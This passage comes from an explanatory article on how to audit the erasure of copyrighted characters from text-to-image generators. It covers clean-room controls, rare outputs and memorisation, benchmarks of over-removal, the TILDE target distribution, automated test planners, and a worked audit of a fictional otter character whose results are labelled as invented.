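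Cohen proves that training can be clean if it uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one training item can affect the model. The proof requires that no protected expression appear in more than one item. Famous characters appear in thousands of pictures, so the proof doesn't apply to most of the characters developers want to erase. Cohen's definitions also cover every possible user and dataset, and no audit can test them all. Cohen doesn't offer the definitions as a legal defence, because copyright law generally makes people liable even for unintentional copying.

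An audit can still borrow the comparison, using three controls.

Running a prompt on the unedited model, as the baseline correction already does, shows whether the prompt worked before the edit, but not what its words alone would produce.

A model trained without the character is the best control for that question. A company may already have one in an older generator that predates the character's first publication. The older generator will differ from the current model in other ways, and if it is weaker, it may draw fewer likenesses because it follows prompts badly. The auditor can check for this by prompting both models with equally detailed descriptions of characters that neither was trained on.

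The third control is an artist who receives only the description. If several artists independently draw something close to Pikachu, the description probably supplies most of the likeness. The auditor should ask the artists afterwards whether they recognised the character and exclude those who did, which will be most of them for Pikachu but few for a minor brand mascot. Artists are also slow, so the sample will be small, and even if none of 20 artists produces a likeness, the upper bound on the rate is still 14%.

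### Outputs that appear once in a thousand attempts

A model that produces a character in one image out of 1,000 on average has a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000 images. Such rare outputs also raise the question of whether the model contains a copy of the work.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) consider when a language model contains a copy of a book. At one extreme, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reliably reproduces the first *Harry Potter* book from a short opening passage, and they expect a court to find that the model contains a copy. At the other, thousands of attempts produced none of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although it was in the training data. They see no copy there in any meaningful legal sense, at least on current evidence.

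Some works fall between these cases and appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that such a model probably holds the ingredients of the work instead of a copy. If one attempt in 1,000 reproduces a book, it seems odd to say that the model stored that text but not the 999 others. They admit that this argument depends on how probable the other outputs are. If the protected passage has a probability of 0.1% and every alternative is far less likely, a program that searches for the most probable text will return the passage every time. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including *Andersen*, according to a disclosure in the article.

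This conclusion concerns the model, so a rare output may still infringe even if the model contains no copy. A failed search also doesn't prove that the model no longer contains the work, because better methods keep finding passages that older ones missed. Lemley and Cooper reject Haviv and colleagues' view that extraction depends too heavily on the prompt to show what a model contains. They argue that the prompt affects whether memorised material becomes visible, not whether it is there.

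Chance is easy to rule out when a model reproduces text. Researchers calculated how likely a model was to produce passages from books published after its training, and got probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A probability of one in 1,000 is therefore strong evidence of memorisation. A model is much more likely to produce a character's likeness by accident than 50 exact words, so image audits can't assume such a low baseline and depend more on the clean-room control.

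### What else the edit removed

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark of Moon and colleagues measures damage to other concepts as well as removal of the target. It covers 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content. Each target has about 16,000 prompts: 10,000 in English, 5,000 translations into five other languages, and 1,000 optimised by a program to defeat the edit.

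To find over-removal, the benchmark selects the 100 dictionary words that CLIP rates closest to the target and generates ten images of each. For the intellectual property targets, these images correctly showed what the word names 57.8% of the time before erasure, 50.3% after UCE and 37.1% after Receler. No method was best on every measure, and Receler was slightly better than UCE at removing the target, which appeared in 2.6% of images after Receler and 3.4% after UCE.

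The table shows what happened to some of Pikachu's neighbours.

| Correct images out of ten after erasing Pikachu | Unedited | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minion | 9 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Banana | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Lemon | 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Yellow bird | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Bananas share only their colour with Pikachu, so a retention test limited to other cartoon characters would miss this damage. With only ten images from one prompt, small differences could be chance, but a fall from eight or nine out of ten to one is hard to explain by chance.

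The choice of neighbours can also reverse the result. UCE kept 69.6% of the dictionary words near an erased style, almost the same as the unedited model's 69.8%, but only 14% of other artists' styles in the earlier comparison of erasure methods. The language of the prompt can change the result too. After erasure with Concept Ablation, the erased celebrities appeared in 2.2% of images from English prompts and 12.8% of images from translated prompts.

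### Deciding what the model should draw instead

Retention tests compare an edited model with some idea of how it ought to behave. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, argue that developers should define that behaviour before choosing an erasure method. They call a model trained from scratch without the target the gold standard. Since that is rarely practical, they aim for the smallest change to the unedited model that sufficiently suppresses the target. For each prompt, the new probability of an image is

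new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−βE)

where E measures how strongly the image shows the target and β (unrelated to Cohen's β) sets the penalty.

Suppose the unedited model responds to "a cartoon mouse" with Mickey Mouse 40% of the time, a brown mouse 45% and a grey mouse 15%. If the penalty divides Mickey's odds by 100, his share falls to 0.7%, while the brown and grey mice rise to about 75% and 25%, keeping their three-to-one ratio. A method that only rewarded the absence of Mickey might leave a model that draws the same brown mouse every time.

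The same penalty works less well when a prompt almost always produces the target. If "Mickey Mouse" produces Mickey 99% of the time, the penalty still leaves him in about half of the images, because all other images together had only a 1% chance to begin with. George and colleagues' formula limits the average evidence of the target over all prompts, so it would allow this if few people typed the name. The penalty they actually used must be much stronger, since four erased characters and celebrities disappeared from about 99% of their images.

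In that test, TILDE retained 64% of related concepts, compared with 57% for UCE and 17% for MACE. But George and colleagues used only 20 prompts per target, with eight images each, and they don't report results for names and descriptions separately. Even if all 20 prompts passed, 14% of similar prompts could still fail.

The gold standard and the smallest change can also give different results. A model trained without Pikachu might occasionally draw something like him from a detailed description, which is acceptable under the gold standard. George and colleagues' formula penalises the image whatever caused it. The gold standard is enough if a developer promises only to remove what the model learned about Pikachu, but a promise that he will never appear needs the stricter standard.

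### Automatic test plans

Much of this work is repetitive, and researchers have started to automate it. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides a software library that runs twelve erasure methods through nine measures under the same conditions. Other tools use a language model to plan the test. In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025), the language model lists concepts close to the target and writes prompts that misspell or describe the target. After ESD had removed Mickey Mouse, CLIP labelled images as Mickey more often for every one of these prompts than for his name, and for half of them the difference was about 30 percentage points. CLIP could choose only between Mickey and ten similar characters, so some of the images it labelled as Mickey may have been poor likenesses.

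*Evaluating and Enhancing Generative Model Unlearning with LLM World Knowledge*, by Scott Mahan and colleagues, describes the successor, autoeval-unlearning. CVPR's *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026) lists the paper among those from a June 2026 workshop. The tool lists a target's broader categories, similar concepts, specific instances, attributes and the things that often appear alongside it. It then asks the language model five questions about each attribute to determine whether it belongs only to the target. From the attributes that do, it finds the two that best bring the target back and writes detailed captions around them.

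This works well for *Star Wars*, which has lightsabers and Chewbacca. For Mickey Mouse, the tool listed ten attributes, including ears and gloves, but classified none as exclusive to him. That leaves the caption step with no attributes to use, even though the combination of these ordinary traits identifies him. For *Harry Potter*, eight of the twelve published captions contain Harry's name. The tool is useful for drafting retention tests and finding ideas for prompts, but a person still needs to remove the names and add combinations of traits.

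### The full audit, with an example

Barnaby Wick is an invented character, an otter who delivers letters at night in a series of picture books. His publisher has asked a developer to remove him from a text-to-image generator, and an auditor tests the removal in eight steps.

1. Fix the traits and thresholds. With a copyright lawyer, the auditor lists Barnaby's protected traits before seeing any outputs: a snail-shaped cap badge, a satchel made from a scallop shell, a lantern hanging from his tail, and the way these fit together. Being an otter or a postman is generic. The developer and publisher agree that the upper bound should be below 2% for each route and that the model should lose no more than ten percentage points of related subjects.
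2. Draw prompts by route. The auditor prepares 300 prompts for each of four routes: his name, facts about the books, descriptions of his appearance, and combinations of ordinary traits from a factorial test. Some adapt prompts from court cases, some are in other languages, and the developer sees none of them. Another 3,000 prompts are a random sample from the service's users.
3. Generate from both models. The edited and unedited models each produce one image per prompt, with filters off. So does an older generator from before the first book, as the clean-room control. The auditor records the versions and sampler settings.
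4. Judge blind. Reviewers with reference pictures decide whether Barnaby is present, without knowing which model made an image or what the prompt was. At five seconds each, the 12,600 images take about 18 hours. Lawyers later assess the images in which reviewers found him.
5. Correct for errors. The auditor mixes in 100 images that a slower panel has confirmed as Barnaby, including partial likenesses from the edited model. Reviewers spot 95, so they probably catch at least 90%. With software judges, the auditor would use the judge-error formula and human labels from each model.
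6. Check retention. Both models draw 30 related subjects, including other otters, other postmen, lanterns and scallop shells.
7. Report each route separately, with the number of prompts and the upper bound.
8. Retest after updates, including further training, new adapters and changes to the sampler, with new prompts.

The results below are invented, like Barnaby.

| Route | Prompts | Unedited | Edited | Upper bound, edited | Older generator |
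|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 300 | 80% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Facts about the books | 300 | 30% | 1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Descriptions of appearance | 300 | 50% | 12% | 15.5% | 2% |
| Ordinary traits combined | 300 | 20% | 8% | 11.1% | 7% |
| Random user prompts | 3,000 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |

Only the name prompts and the random user prompts meet the 2% limit. Allowing for the reviewers' misses raises the bound for names slightly, to 1.1%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the five is too low could be as high as 25%. To be 95% confident in all five, the auditor would need 99% confidence in each, and the bound for names would rise to about 1.5% before allowing for the misses.

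The edited model drew Barnaby from 12% of the descriptions, compared with 2% for the older generator. The ten-point gap has a margin of error of about four points, so the descriptions alone probably don't explain it. The edited model probably still contains something about him, unless it is much better at following descriptions. For ordinary traits, the gap is one point and could plausibly be from −3 to 5. Most of those likenesses probably come from the prompts, but they still count against the 2% limit because the parties agreed to limit every likeness, whatever its source.

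Prompts that describe Barnaby produce 36 images that evoke him. The lawyers consider 14 of these too similar to his protected expression and are unsure about eight more. So 12% of the outputs from these prompts evoke Barnaby, but between 4.7% and 7.3% may infringe.

Overall, the model draws 81% of the related subjects correctly, down from 88%, and that drop is within the agreed limit. But its accuracy on otters in caps fell from 90% to 40%, and the report should include this result because the average doesn't show it.

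A separate search runs for 1,000 attempts to find the prompt that most often produces Barnaby. The most effective prompt it finds produces him in 45 of 100 fresh images. The developer therefore can't promise that the model is unable to draw him, though the result for user prompts still holds because customers may almost never type anything like that prompt.

The auditor can therefore support a fairly narrow claim. In this version of the model, with these settings, Barnaby's name produces him at most about 1% of the time, and ordinary users' prompts do so at most about 0.1% of the time. Descriptions of him still produce him in roughly one image in eight.
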